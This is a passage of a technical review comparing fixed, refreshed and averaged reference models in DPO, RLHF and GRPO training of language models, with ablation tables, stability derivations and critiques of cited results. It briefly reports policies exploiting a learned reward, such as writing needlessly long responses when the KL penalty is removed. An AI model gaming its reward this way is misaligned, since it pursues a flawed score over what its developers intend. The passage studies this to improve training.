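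Lowering $\alpha$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In an ablation with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05, this steadily raised both performance and response length. At $\alpha = 0$, where the penalty disappears, the policy began to exploit the reward. It wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them lacked the end-of-response token. Most of the benefit therefore came from weakening the penalty, but removing it entirely was harmful. Varying $\beta$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ made little difference, even though in the exact solution the limit depends only on the product $\alpha\beta$. The cap on the weights may have hidden the effect of $\beta$.

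He et al. also report that DAR earns more reward than the baselines at the same KL divergence. But the divergence they plot for DAR is a weighted sum of the two penalties, in which the divergence from the starting model has a weight of only $\alpha = 0.1$. The other penalty, the divergence from the current model, is small because that model is recent. The plot therefore doesn't compare policies at equal distance from the starting model.

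### A better path or a lost safeguard

A proximal-point method replaces one hard optimization problem with a series of easier ones, each with a penalty for moving far from the previous solution. Hard updates of the reference model fit this description, and their final objective is the unpenalized reward. On this reading, the moving reference helps the policy find good responses that direct training would miss.

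Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the best theoretical case for a moving reference. With a fixed reference model, a policy can come close to the highest reward only if the KL penalty is weak, and a weak penalty gives little protection during training. They construct a problem where the starting model produces the best response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training makes that response exponentially rare before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout. No fixed KL penalty can prevent this and still let the policy end up near the optimum.

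A smaller example shows how the best response can become less likely under a policy gradient. Suppose it has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a second has reward 0.9 and probability 2/3, and a third has reward 0 and probability 1/6. The average reward is 0.77. A policy gradient changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.039 for the best response and 0.089 for the second. The second response's logit rises more because the policy samples that response more often, and the probability of the best one falls. An exact round with $\beta = 0.5$ would instead raise the odds of the best response against the second by 22%, however rare the best response was.

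Huang and colleagues show that if each round is solved exactly, the shortfall from the highest possible reward is at most $\beta \log C/K$ after $K$ rounds, where $C$ is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best response. For $C = 6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the bound is 0.9 after one round and 0.18 after five. They prove nearly the same bound for inexact rounds that come very close to the exact solution. For five rounds and $C = 6$, the proof requires a KL divergence of at most about 0.00004 per round. Rounds that miss this threshold may still satisfy the bound, but brief rounds of offline DPO have no comparable guarantee. DPO also doesn't weight its pairs by how often the policy samples them, so the failure of policy gradients in these examples doesn't directly apply to it.

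The theory also assumes that the reward is correct. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, then after $K$ rounds the exponent also contains $K/\beta$ times the error. Suppose the reward gap of 1 in the running example is an error, and the favoured response is no better than the other. A fixed reference model limits the odds in its favour to 7 to 1, while five hard updates raise them to 22,000 to 1. With further updates, the policy converges to the response with the highest score, even if that score is wrong.

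New judgments in each round reduce this risk. If the errors in different rounds are independent, they partly cancel and their sum grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, while the true reward gap grows as $K$. The risk is greatest when every round uses the same reward model or the same set of labels. Even with new judgments, the rounds aren't fully independent if each policy's errors carry over through the reference model, as Fu and Xue argue.

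Some methods remove the penalty on purpose. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) treats preference learning as a game between policies and aims for the equilibrium of the unpenalized game. Its convergence proof requires the reference model to move to the equilibrium of each penalized game in turn. Because these equilibria are hard to detect in practice, the method updates the reference after a fixed number of iterations.

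Both readings can be true of the same run. Separating them would require giving the fixed-reference run an equally weak penalty. The equal-KL comparison for TR-DPO came close to this and supported the better-path reading, but it used only one small model.

### Fixed and refreshed references in iterated DPO

Each round of iterated DPO consists of generating responses, labelling them and training on the resulting pairs. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) treat the choice of reference model as a way to control the strength of regularization. Training optimizes the penalized reward if the starting model remains the reference, but optimizes the reward alone if the latest policy becomes the reference each round.

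They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, over three rounds that each used new responses. A response counted as good if its final answer was correct. For the runs that refreshed the reference, the third column below shows $\beta$ divided by the number of rounds, as the ideal formula suggests.

| Reference model | $\beta$ | Effective $\beta$ after three rounds | GSM8K | MATH |
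|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Refreshed | 0.5 | 0.17 | 82.8% | 49.7% |
| Refreshed | 0.1 | 0.03 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Refreshed | 0.01 | 0.003 | 81.7% | 50.1% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, refreshing the reference gained 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. Xiong and colleagues ran only one fixed-reference setting, so a smaller $\beta$ might have done as well. The refreshed run at $\beta = 0.5$ is more informative because it scored 2.9 and 1.7 points higher than the fixed run, even though the ideal formula implies that it ended with a stronger penalty. This favours the better-path reading, but the gaps are just under twice the sampling error of the tests, and DPO on clean labels has no exact solution to which the formula could apply.

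The run with the weakest penalty improved most in the first round but fell behind later. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity. Each policy generates the training responses for the next round, and a policy whose responses have become too similar provides fewer useful contrasts. Taking a third of the responses from the previous round's model, as the main runs did, raised the MATH score from 49.5% to 51.2%. Training mostly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the starting model solved about as many problems as the trained models.

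A reward based on checked answers leaves far less room for overoptimization than a learned reward. Xiong and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty helped because their reward was accurate, and they note that earlier iterated DPO for chat kept improving with a fixed reference model. Their result is good evidence for refreshing the reference model on problems with reliable answers, but weak evidence for doing so on human preferences.

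Xu and colleagues found a larger effect in a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model trained on its own responses. Accuracy was 50% with a frozen reference model, 68% when the reference was refreshed every 2,000 steps, 71% at both 1,000 and 500 steps, and 73% at 200. SimPO, which has no reference model, reached 75%. Their explanation is that DPO's gradient weight fades during training and each refresh restores it. But their usual test compares the probabilities the model assigns to two solutions, on 100 problems. If they used it here, the frozen run did no better than chance, and the differences among the other runs are too small to rank them. In a separate measurement, SimPO moved 82 times further from its starting model than DPO with a frozen reference.

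Other comparisons change the data along with the reference model. *sDPO* (2024) splits the preference data into parts and uses the model trained on one part as the reference for the next. This beat training on all the data at once. After the first step, the reference model's log-odds for the chosen over the rejected response rose by an average of 13.5. The paper warns against using a reference model that has already trained on the same pairs. In that case, refreshing the reference counts the same judgments twice.

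Gou and Nguyen (2024), in *Mixed Preference Optimization*, trained a model with DPO on easily distinguished pairs, then used it as both the starting point and the reference model for PPO on the harder prompts. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the average reward was 2.80, against 2.51 for ordinary PPO. With a different threshold for what counts as easy, the average was 2.22, so the split of the data mattered at least as much as the better reference model. The scores come from the reward model used in training, so we can't tell from them whether the policy has overoptimized it.

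The clearest sign that a moving reference can weaken regularization comes from *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), which tested whether repeated training exaggerates a model's personality. It put a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through cycles of DPO for personas such as a misanthropic one. The traits grew stronger when each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and used it as the reference, but not when each cycle used the initial model for both. Because the starting weights and the reference changed together, the results don't separate their effects. Continuing from the previous model while keeping the initial one as the reference would show whether regularization toward the initial model is enough by itself to stop the growth.

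## Averaged reference models in RLHF with a learned reward

For any one preference pair, DPO's reference model affects only the size of the update. In RLHF, however, the KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model. Replacing a fixed reference with a running average of the policy therefore changes the direction of that pull and weakens the main protection against overoptimizing a learned reward.

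### An ablation of PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested an averaged reference as one of three additions to PPO. Their baseline used a batch size of 64, one reward per response and a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$. They first added advantage normalization, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread. They then enlarged the batch and finally replaced the fixed reference model with an EMA of the policy.

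The dialogue task used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. A reward model not used in training scored the results. The two programming tasks used the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. The APPS columns show the percentage of problems solved within five attempts at three levels of difficulty, and the CodeContest column shows the percentage solved within 1,000 attempts.

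| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + averaged reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

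Advantage normalization made the largest difference on every task. On the programming tasks, the averaged reference accounted for between 8% and 22% of the improvement over baseline PPO. That comparison understates its importance, because much of the improvement only recovered performance that baseline PPO had lost. Measured from the supervised model, the averaged reference accounted for between 31% and 43% of PPO's gain on APPS. Xu and colleagues added the averaged reference last, so the table doesn't show its effect without the other two techniques.

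Some of these gains are also very small in absolute terms. Every CodeContest figure is a whole number of problems out of 117, the size of that dataset's validation set, so the averaged reference solved two more problems. Xu and colleagues used the same kind of validation data to choose checkpoints. The APPS test set has 3,000 interview problems and 1,000 at each of the other levels. With those sizes, the interview gain of 3.4 points is about 3.5 standard errors, but the other two gains are only about one standard error each. These standard errors do not include variation between training runs, for which the table gives no estimate.

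Only the dialogue task had a learned reward, and the averaged reference added 0.002 there. On the programming task, the reward was 10 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise. The ablation is therefore modest evidence for using an averaged reference when the reward is checkable, but almost none when the reward is learned.

Xu and colleagues say the gain arises because the policy changes quickly, so a fixed reference may hold it too close to the supervised model on difficult tasks. Lowering $\beta$ would be a simpler way to loosen this constraint. They varied $\beta$, probably with the averaged reference, since the dialogue score at the default value matches the full recipe's. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raised the dialogue score from 0.718 to 0.720, as much as averaging the reference had. On APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, the same change lowered the average score from 15.1% to 14.1%,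 and removing the penalty lowered it to 13.0%. A penalty toward a moving reference was therefore still useful for programming, but it is unknown whether a weaker penalty toward a fixed reference would have done as well.

### The weights that InstructGPT averaged

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, states in its appendix that the supervised models that initialized the policies also computed the KL reward. The same paragraph reports an EMA of "the weights" with a decay rate of 0.992 but does not connect this average to the reference model. The natural reading is that OpenAI averaged the policy's weights during training and kept the reference model fixed, although Xu and colleagues credit the averaged reference model to this paper.

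InstructGPT's success is not evidence for the technique that Xu and colleagues tested, because an average kept outside the loss does not affect training, whereas an averaged reference model changes every update.

InstructGPT's decay rate gives a mean lag of 124 steps. The run used 500 batches of 512 responses, with each batch split into eight parts for separate updates. The lag was about 3% of the run if OpenAI updated the average after every part, or about 25% if it did so after every batch.

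### WARP's three uses of weight averaging

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, did put an averaged model in the KL penalty, and combined it with two other kinds of averaging. They start by training two or more policies separately from the same initial weights, on the same prompts in different orders. Each policy has its own averaged reference. After the policy writes a response $y$ to prompt $x$, the training reward is

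$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\bar\theta}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average, updated at every step with weight $\mu$ on the current policy. The policy gradient is REINFORCE, which has no value network.

The second stage merges the trained policies. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes in weights that two runs produced, and $\Omega$ the angle between them. An equal spherical merge is

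$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2\cos(\Omega/2)}$$

applied to each layer separately. Ramé and colleagues found that the changes from different runs are close to perpendicular. An ordinary average of two perpendicular changes of equal length is 29% shorter than either one, which moves the merged model back toward the start. The spherical merge keeps the full length. It earned more reward than the ordinary average, at a slightly higher KL divergence.

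The third stage moves the merged model most of the way back to the initial weights, usually keeping 30% of the change. This works because KL divergence falls faster than the reward gain. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so keeping 30% of the change leaves about 9% of the divergence but roughly 30% of the reward gain. The resulting model is the starting point for another round of all three stages.

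An earlier study, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), supports this last step. It compared model averaging to KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty partly prevented the model from forgetting earlier abilities, but averaging gave a much better balance between alignment and forgetting.

### A limit on speed instead of distance

Ramé and colleagues expect the averaged reference to help in two ways. The penalty relaxes automatically as the reference moves away from the starting model. The average may also be a better model than the latest policy, in which case pulling the policy toward it is useful.

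A model with one parameter shows how the penalty relaxes. Suppose the reward pushes the parameter forward by 1 unit per step and the penalty pulls it back by 1% of its distance from the reference. With a fixed reference, the parameter stops after moving 100 units. With an averaged reference and $\mu = 0.01$, the gap between the parameter and the reference settles at about 50 units, and both keep moving at half a unit per step. The penalty now limits how fast the parameter moves rather than how far, and in this respect an averaged reference resembles ratio clipping more than it resembles the fixed penalty it replaces.

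In practice the push from the reward weakens as training succeeds, so the policy would not move at a constant speed, but the update rate still matters. Ramé and colleagues report $\mu = 0.01$ in their general set-up but $\mu = 0.1$ in the experiment that compares reference models. At 0.1, the parameter in the example would move at 92% of its unpenalized speed. Even at 0.01, the initial weights make up less than 1% of the reference after 500 of the 9,000 training steps.

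The comparison used Google's Gemma 7B and measured each policy's KL divergence from the supervised starting model. With a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for $\beta = 0.1$ and about −0.46 for $\beta = 0.01$. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly, but the divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps and Ramé and colleagues stopped the run. The averaged reference with $\beta = 0.1$ matched the reward of the fixed reference with $\beta = 0.01$ at low divergence, then reached higher rewards.

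This is better evidence than most comparisons of moving references, because it includes a weaker fixed penalty and measures distance from the same starting model. At low divergence, lowering $\beta$ worked as well as averaging the reference. Averaging did better only at higher divergence, where Ramé and colleagues warn that their reward model is less accurate. They used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no stronger one to check whether the extra reward reflected a real improvement.

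### How much the averaged reference contributes to WARP

Side-by-side comparisons with other models provide a partial check. Raters' judgments were scored from −1.5 ("much worse") to 1.5 ("much better"), with ties at 0. Against Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, the policy trained with only the averaged reference scored 0.07, and Google's existing Gemma 7B 1.1 scored 0.08. WARP scored 0.13 after one full round and 0.18 after three, and two more rounds did not improve on that.

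Merging and interpolation therefore account for WARP's whole lead over Gemma 1.1 in this comparison. The averaged reference may still have made the merged policies better, but these comparisons include no policy trained with a fixed reference. Extra computation may also explain part of the improvement, since three rounds with two policies each took 46,000 training steps in total, compared with 9,000 for a single first-round policy.

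WARP also scored 66.8% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, against 55.6% for Gemma 1.1. This compares two complete training recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the averaged reference.

The averaged reference removes the pull toward the starting point, and the interpolation stage restores it. An implementation that uses only the averaged reference has the weaker penalty without this correction.

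Later work has continued to use an averaged reference model without settling how much it helps. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses one to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model against a learned reward. Its experiments compare offline, periodic and online learning from feedback, so they don't show whether averaging helps.

Other results from 2026 suggest two changes. First, Zhang and Ba keep the averaged reference but penalize each token only for its own departure from it. WARP subtracts the log-ratio for the whole response from the reward, so a token's update also depends on how far all later tokens depart from the reference. Zhang and Ba argue that their penalty works better for long reasoning with reliable rewards. Second, He and colleagues keep the starting model in the penalty. Without it, their policy exploited the learned reward. WARP's interpolation may help to limit such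 exploitation.

### A delayed copy as an opponent

A delayed copy can also affect the reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the probability that a person prefers the first of two responses. The policy writes one response and an opponent writes the other. The policy's reward is its predicted probability of winning, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model.

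Munos and colleagues chose this approach because giving each response a single score cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of rewards fits all three preferences. The best policy is then a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the preferences are equally strong, this policy chooses each response a third of the time.

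Training against the latest version of the policy can fail to find this mixture. If the current policy mostly writes A, training moves the next one toward C, which beats A. The policy after that moves toward B, and the following one returns to A. Fictitious play, a classical method, instead trains each new policy against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. The mixture converges to the equilibrium even if the individual policies keep cycling.

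Storing and sampling from every earlier language model would be too expensive. Munos and colleagues tried two substitutes, each with a single opponent:

- Nash-EMA uses a model whose weights are an EMA of the policy's past weights. Averaging weights is not the same as mixing the models' responses, so the guarantee for fictitious play doesn't carry over.
- Nash-MD blends the current policy with the reference model by averaging their log-probabilities for each token. A mixing weight of 0 gives ordinary self-play, and a weight of 1 makes the fixed reference model the opponent.

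Nash-MD has been proven to converge in an idealized version with exact updates and a separate probability for every response. After $T$ updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. The experiments used $\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 steps, which gives a bound of 12.5, a loose guarantee even for the idealized version.

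The ideal version also penalizes distance from the blended model, as in the method of He and colleagues, while the practical version penalizes only distance from the fixed reference. Munos and colleagues show that the two penalties have the same gradient, up to a constant factor, when the blend is updated after every gradient step. The policy is then identical to its current copy in the blend, so that copy contributes nothing to the gradient.

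### How the opponents compared

Munos and colleagues trained the policies to summarize Reddit posts, with the same learning rate and penalty for every opponent. The table shows how often each policy beat the one trained by self-play and a policy trained by ordinary RLHF. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, which is much bigger than the models being trained.

| Opponent in training | Wins against self-play | Wins against RLHF |
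|---|---|---|
| Latest policy (self-play) | – | 48.9% |
| Blend with 12.5% reference model | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| Blend with 25% reference model | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Blend with 37.5% reference model | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Blend with 50% reference model | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Blend with 75% reference model | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| Reference model only | 21.1% | 14.8% |
| EMA with decay 0.999 | 44.5% | 46.8% |
| EMA with decay 0.9995 | 36.2% | 32.0% |

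The best policy was trained against a blend with a small share of the reference model. Performance dropped sharply once that share exceeded half. The mixing weight alone doesn't easily explain the fall from 59.2% to 50.4% and the rise back to 54.5%, so differences of a few points between neighbouring settings are weak evidence. Under the preference model used in training, the 12.5% blend had a smaller lead over self-play, at 54.7% after accounting for each policy's KL penalty, with a margin of error of up to 3.2 points.

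Training against either averaged opponent did worse than self-play, and the slower opponent did worse than the faster one. In a run of 10,000 steps, the faster opponent had a mean lag of 999 steps and the slower one 1,999. The paper's formula for the average uses the initial weights where a running average would use the previous average. If the formula is taken literally, an opponent with decay 0.999 would be almost identical to the reference model. But the policy trained against that opponent beat the one trained against the reference model 74.3% of the time, so Munos and colleagues probably used an ordinary EMA.

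Fictitious play motivates evaluating the averaged policy instead of the latest one. With the slower EMA, the averaged model beat the final policy in 65.9% of comparisons, but it was only about level with self-play, at 48.8%. With the faster EMA, averaging made little difference.

These results provide no evidence that an averaged opponent prevented harmful cycling, but there may have been little cycling to prevent in summarization. On held-out human judgments, the preference model's accuracy peaked at about 78%, against 76% for a reward model of the same size, so giving each summary a single score captured most of what the preference model could predict. An averaged opponent might be more useful on a task where preferences are cyclic. The ranking is also tentative because Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately and present the experiments as a demonstration.

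Later theory has weakened the case for an older opponent. As Munos and colleagues note, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a policy can converge to the equilibrium of the penalized game while playing against its latest version. The proof relies on a penalty for moving away from a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The proven convergence rate depends on the smallest nonzero probability that the reference model assigns to any response, which is tiny for language models, whereas Nash-MD's rate does not. The penalty can therefore be enough to stop the cycling, although the blended opponent may speed up convergence.

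## Averaged reference models in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

An averaged reference model helped PPO more on programming, where running the code checks the answer, than on dialogue, where a learned model supplies the reward. A checkable reward is harder to exploit, so a policy can move far from its starting point with less risk. In *EMA Policy Gradient* (ICML 2026), Zhang and Ba tested an averaged reference on mathematics and on questions that require a search engine. They changed both GRPO's reference model and its estimate of the KL penalty, and the new estimate produced most of their largest gain.

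### The gap between the policy and its average

At each step the policy follows the reward gradient $g_t$ minus the gradient of the penalty, and the reference model $\bar\theta$ follows the policy:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\big(g_t - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta}\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta_t})\big), \qquad \bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, not the update weight it denoted in TR-DPO. The penalty has strength $\beta$, and the average keeps a share $\eta$ of its old weights.

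Let $\delta_t = \theta_t - \bar\theta_t$ be the gap between the policy's weights and the average. When the gap is small, the KL divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\delta_t^\top F\delta_t$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. The gradient of the penalty is then $F\delta_t$, and subtracting the second update from the first gives

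$$\delta_{t+1} = (\eta I - \alpha\beta F)\,\delta_t + \alpha g_t$$

Suppose $g$ and $F$ barely change for a while. Along an eigenvector of $F$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the existing gap by $\eta - \alpha\beta\lambda$. The gap settles if this factor lies between −1 and 1. It cannot reach 1, because $\eta$ is below 1 and $F$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the only danger is a factor of −1 or lower. The direction with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, gets there first. Training is therefore stable when

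$$\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max} < 1 + \eta$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.99$, the limit on $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1,990. At $\lambda = 500$, each step multiplies a disturbance by 0.49, roughly halving it. At $\lambda = 1{,}500$, the factor is −0.51, so the policy overshoots the average and swings back, but still settles. At $\lambda = 2{,}100$, the factor is −1.11, and the swings grow by 11% per step.

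A fixed reference model corresponds to $\eta = 1$, which raises the limit on $\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max}$ from 1.99 to 2. The difference is so small that this stability condition gives no reason to prefer an averaged reference. The condition also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas Zhang and Ba trained with Adam, so the formula does not directly give a safe learning rate for their runs.

The same equation is more informative about speed. Once the gap has settled, the policy moves in each direction at a fraction

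$$\frac{1-\eta}{(1-\eta) + \alpha\beta\lambda}$$

of the speed it would have without a penalty. In the example, this is 99% at $\lambda = 0.1$, 50% at $\lambda = 10$ and 2% at $\lambda = 500$. An averaged reference mainly slows the changes that would alter the model's outputs most. A fixed reference would eventually stop movement in all three directions.

### Separating the two changes on search tasks

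In the search experiments, Zhang and Ba trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to issue search queries while it reasoned. They tested it on three sets of general questions and four sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. The last three rows of the table show results for the averaged reference alone and then with each of two versions of the new KL estimate.

| Training | General questions | Multi-hop questions | Average of all seven sets |
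|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| WARP | 14.2% | 7.8% | 10.6% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 47.2% | 19.1% | 31.2% |
| GRPO, averaged reference | 51.2% | 22.5% | 34.8% |
| + new estimate, forward KL | 50.9% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| + new estimate, reverse KL | 52.6% | 33.4% | 41.6% |

The averaged reference added 3.6 of the 10.4 points between GRPO and the best result. It accounted for about three quarters of the gain on general questions, but only about a quarter on multi-hop questions. Its largest gain, 6.6 points, was on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without that set, the average gain would be about 3 points. The results have no error ranges, but the averaged reference scored higher on all seven sets.

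GRPO estimates the KL penalty from the one token that the policy sampled. If $w$ is that token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, the estimate is $w - \log w - 1$. Its average is correct, but differentiating it in the usual way gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, the forward KL $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The new estimate sums the divergence exactly over the most probable tokens and uses the sampled token only to correct for the rest, so the penalty also reflects likely tokens that the policy did not sample.

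Zhang and Ba compare this to distillation, where a model learns from another model's full output probabilities. With an averaged reference, it resembles self-distillation from an averaged teacher, although this teacher has no extra information and the reward still comes from checked answers. The direction of the KL divergence made little difference (40.6% against 41.6%). This fits the quadratic approximation, in which both directions are the same when the reference is close to the policy.

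The gain also depended on the starting model. When Zhang and Ba started from an instruction-tuned version of the same model, the two changes together raised the average only from 33.6% to 37.0%.

### What changed in the mathematics runs

The mathematics experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and about 40,000 problems with known answers. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, GRPO scored 50.8% and Zhang and Ba's method scored 53.9%. Their averages over six tests were 50.3% and 52.8%.

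In their discussion of the results, Zhang and Ba credit this gain to the averaged reference, but in the abstract they credit both the averaged reference and the new KL estimate, and the results table labels the run with the name of the full method. If the new KL estimate helped at all, the 3.1 points on OlympiadBench are an upper estimate of what the averaged reference contributed. Some of the other gains are also small in absolute terms. The AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so the improvement from 40.0% to 44.6% on the 2024 problems is about 1.4 more problems solved per attempt.

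The method also helped the model solve more problems when it had 16 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning on reasoning often raises single-attempt accuracy but narrows the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts. The gain at 16 attempts suggests the method did not simply concentrate probability on solutions that GRPO had already made likely.

### Penalties for one token or for the rest of the response

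The KL penalty can enter training in two ways. A whole-response penalty subtracts the log-ratio of the complete response from the reward. A token-level penalty is a separate term in the loss, which compares the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference model at each position. Let $\rho_n$ be the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model for the $n$th token. The gradients of the two penalties are

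$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \Big(\sum_{m\ge n}\rho_m\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_n)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \rho_n\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_n)\Big]$$

where each probability also depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The first holds every token responsible for its own departure from the reference and for all later ones. Earlier departures drop out because the choice of a token cannot affect them.

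Suppose the first word of a solution determines whether it uses method A or method B, and the policy and the reference model give each choice the same probability. Suppose also that the policy has learned a new way to carry out method B, to which the reference model assigns low probability. A whole-response penalty then discourages the first word of method B because large log-ratios follow it, whereas a token-level penalty acts only on the later words.

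The whole-response penalty gives the correct gradient of the standard objective, but it becomes noisy in long responses. If the log-ratios of 4,000 tokens vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum is about 63 times that of a single log-ratio. PPO for language models usually computes its penalty at every token, but the effect is close to a whole-response penalty because PPO adds the penalty to the reward and a policy gradient credits each token with later rewards.

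Zhang and Ba's main evidence for the token-level penalty is WARP's average of 10.6% on the search tasks, far below ordinary GRPO. WARP has an averaged reference and a whole-response penalty, but it also uses a different policy gradient, and its full recipe moves the trained weights most of the way back to the start. The untrained base model scored only 5.9% on these tasks, so moving the weights back toward it could lower the score substantially. A comparison that changed only the penalty would be far stronger evidence. The whole-response penalty is also still used with GRPO. *ToolLIFT* (2026), which trains models to plan the use of software tools, subtracts the log-ratio from the reward with $\beta = 0.001$ and has no separate KL term.

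### A lag as long as a target network's

The revised version of *EMA Policy Gradient* uses $\eta = 0.99$ and updates the average every 10 steps, which gives a mean lag of about 995 steps. This is almost the same as the lag of the target network that Lillicrap and colleagues used for continuous control, and more than a thousand times the lag of TR-DPO's softly updated reference if that reference was updated at every step. Zhang and Ba took the ten-step interval from a Q-learning implementation.

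The reward comes from the answer checker and would be the same without the average, so the averaged reference isn't a target network despite the match in timing. The method also doesn't seem to need such a long lag, since the first version of the paper recommended $\eta$ between 0.9 and 0.95 with the new KL estimate, for mean lags of about 95 to 195 steps. The two recommendations give very different reference models in a short run. After 500 steps, the initial weights still make up 61% of the average at $\eta = 0.99$, but only 0.5% at $\eta = 0.9$. In a run of a few hundred steps at $\eta = 0.99$, the reference model therefore remains mostly the initial model, and the penalty relaxes much less than one would expect with a moving average.

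### Hard resets in long runs

Long training runs often replace the reference model outright. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training R1-Zero, a reasoning model, for 10,400 steps with $\beta = 0.001$ and copying the latest policy into the reference model every 400 steps, so the reference lagged the policy by 200 steps on average. If each of the 26 rounds had reached its exact solution on the same reward, the effective $\beta$ would have been about 0.00004 by the end. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so repeated resets are compatible with a very large improvement, although it's unclear from this run alone how much they contributed.

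In *Scaling Up RL*, part of NVIDIA's work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Instead of following a schedule, they reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving, or when the KL divergence suddenly rose. Their explanation is that the KL term had come to dominate the loss and was shrinking the policy's updates.

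The usual estimate of the penalty may explain why this happened even though their $\beta$ was only 0.0001. If the policy samples a token that it gave a probability of 0.00001 and the reference model gave 0.5, then $w$ is 50,000 and the token's penalty is about 5 even after multiplication by $\beta$. Such tokens are rare, but long responses offer many chances to sample one. Resetting the reference model to the current policy returns every $w$ to 1.

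The clearest evidence on resets comes from the end of the first run. When Liu and colleagues extended that run without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset the reference model and continued with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. But each reset also cleared the optimizer's running statistics, so the new reference model may not explain all of the improvement. Later resets are harder to interpret because they often coincided with new data, a changed reward or more responses per prompt.

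A controlled comparison suggests that the value of a reset depends on the loss. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, trained with three methods, with and without periodic refreshes, and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Fixed reference | Refreshed reference |
|---|---|---|
| GGPO, their method | 33.0 | 46.6 |
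| AGRO | 41.5 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | About 42.5 | About 42.5 |

GGPO and AGRO both subtract $\beta$ times the log-ratio to the reference from each response's reward, then train the policy until the results are equal across the responses to a prompt, at which point the gradient is zero. The reference model therefore determines where training ends, and refreshing it sets a new endpoint. GRPO's main loss has no such endpoint because it continues to favour the better responses in each group, so changing the reference has less effect. Zhang and Zhang prove that the $\beta/T$ rule for $T$ exact rounds applies here, so a smaller $\beta$ might have recovered some of the 13.6 points that GGPO lost with a fixed reference.

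### Very recent references and no reference at all

Some methods penalize the policy for moving away from the sampling model, which is the most recent reference available. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in its GRPO baseline, where the models train from scratch and have no useful starting point to preserve. The penalty has the same formula as a penalty toward the starting model, but it is a trust region that keeps the policy near the model that generated the current responses while training reuses them.

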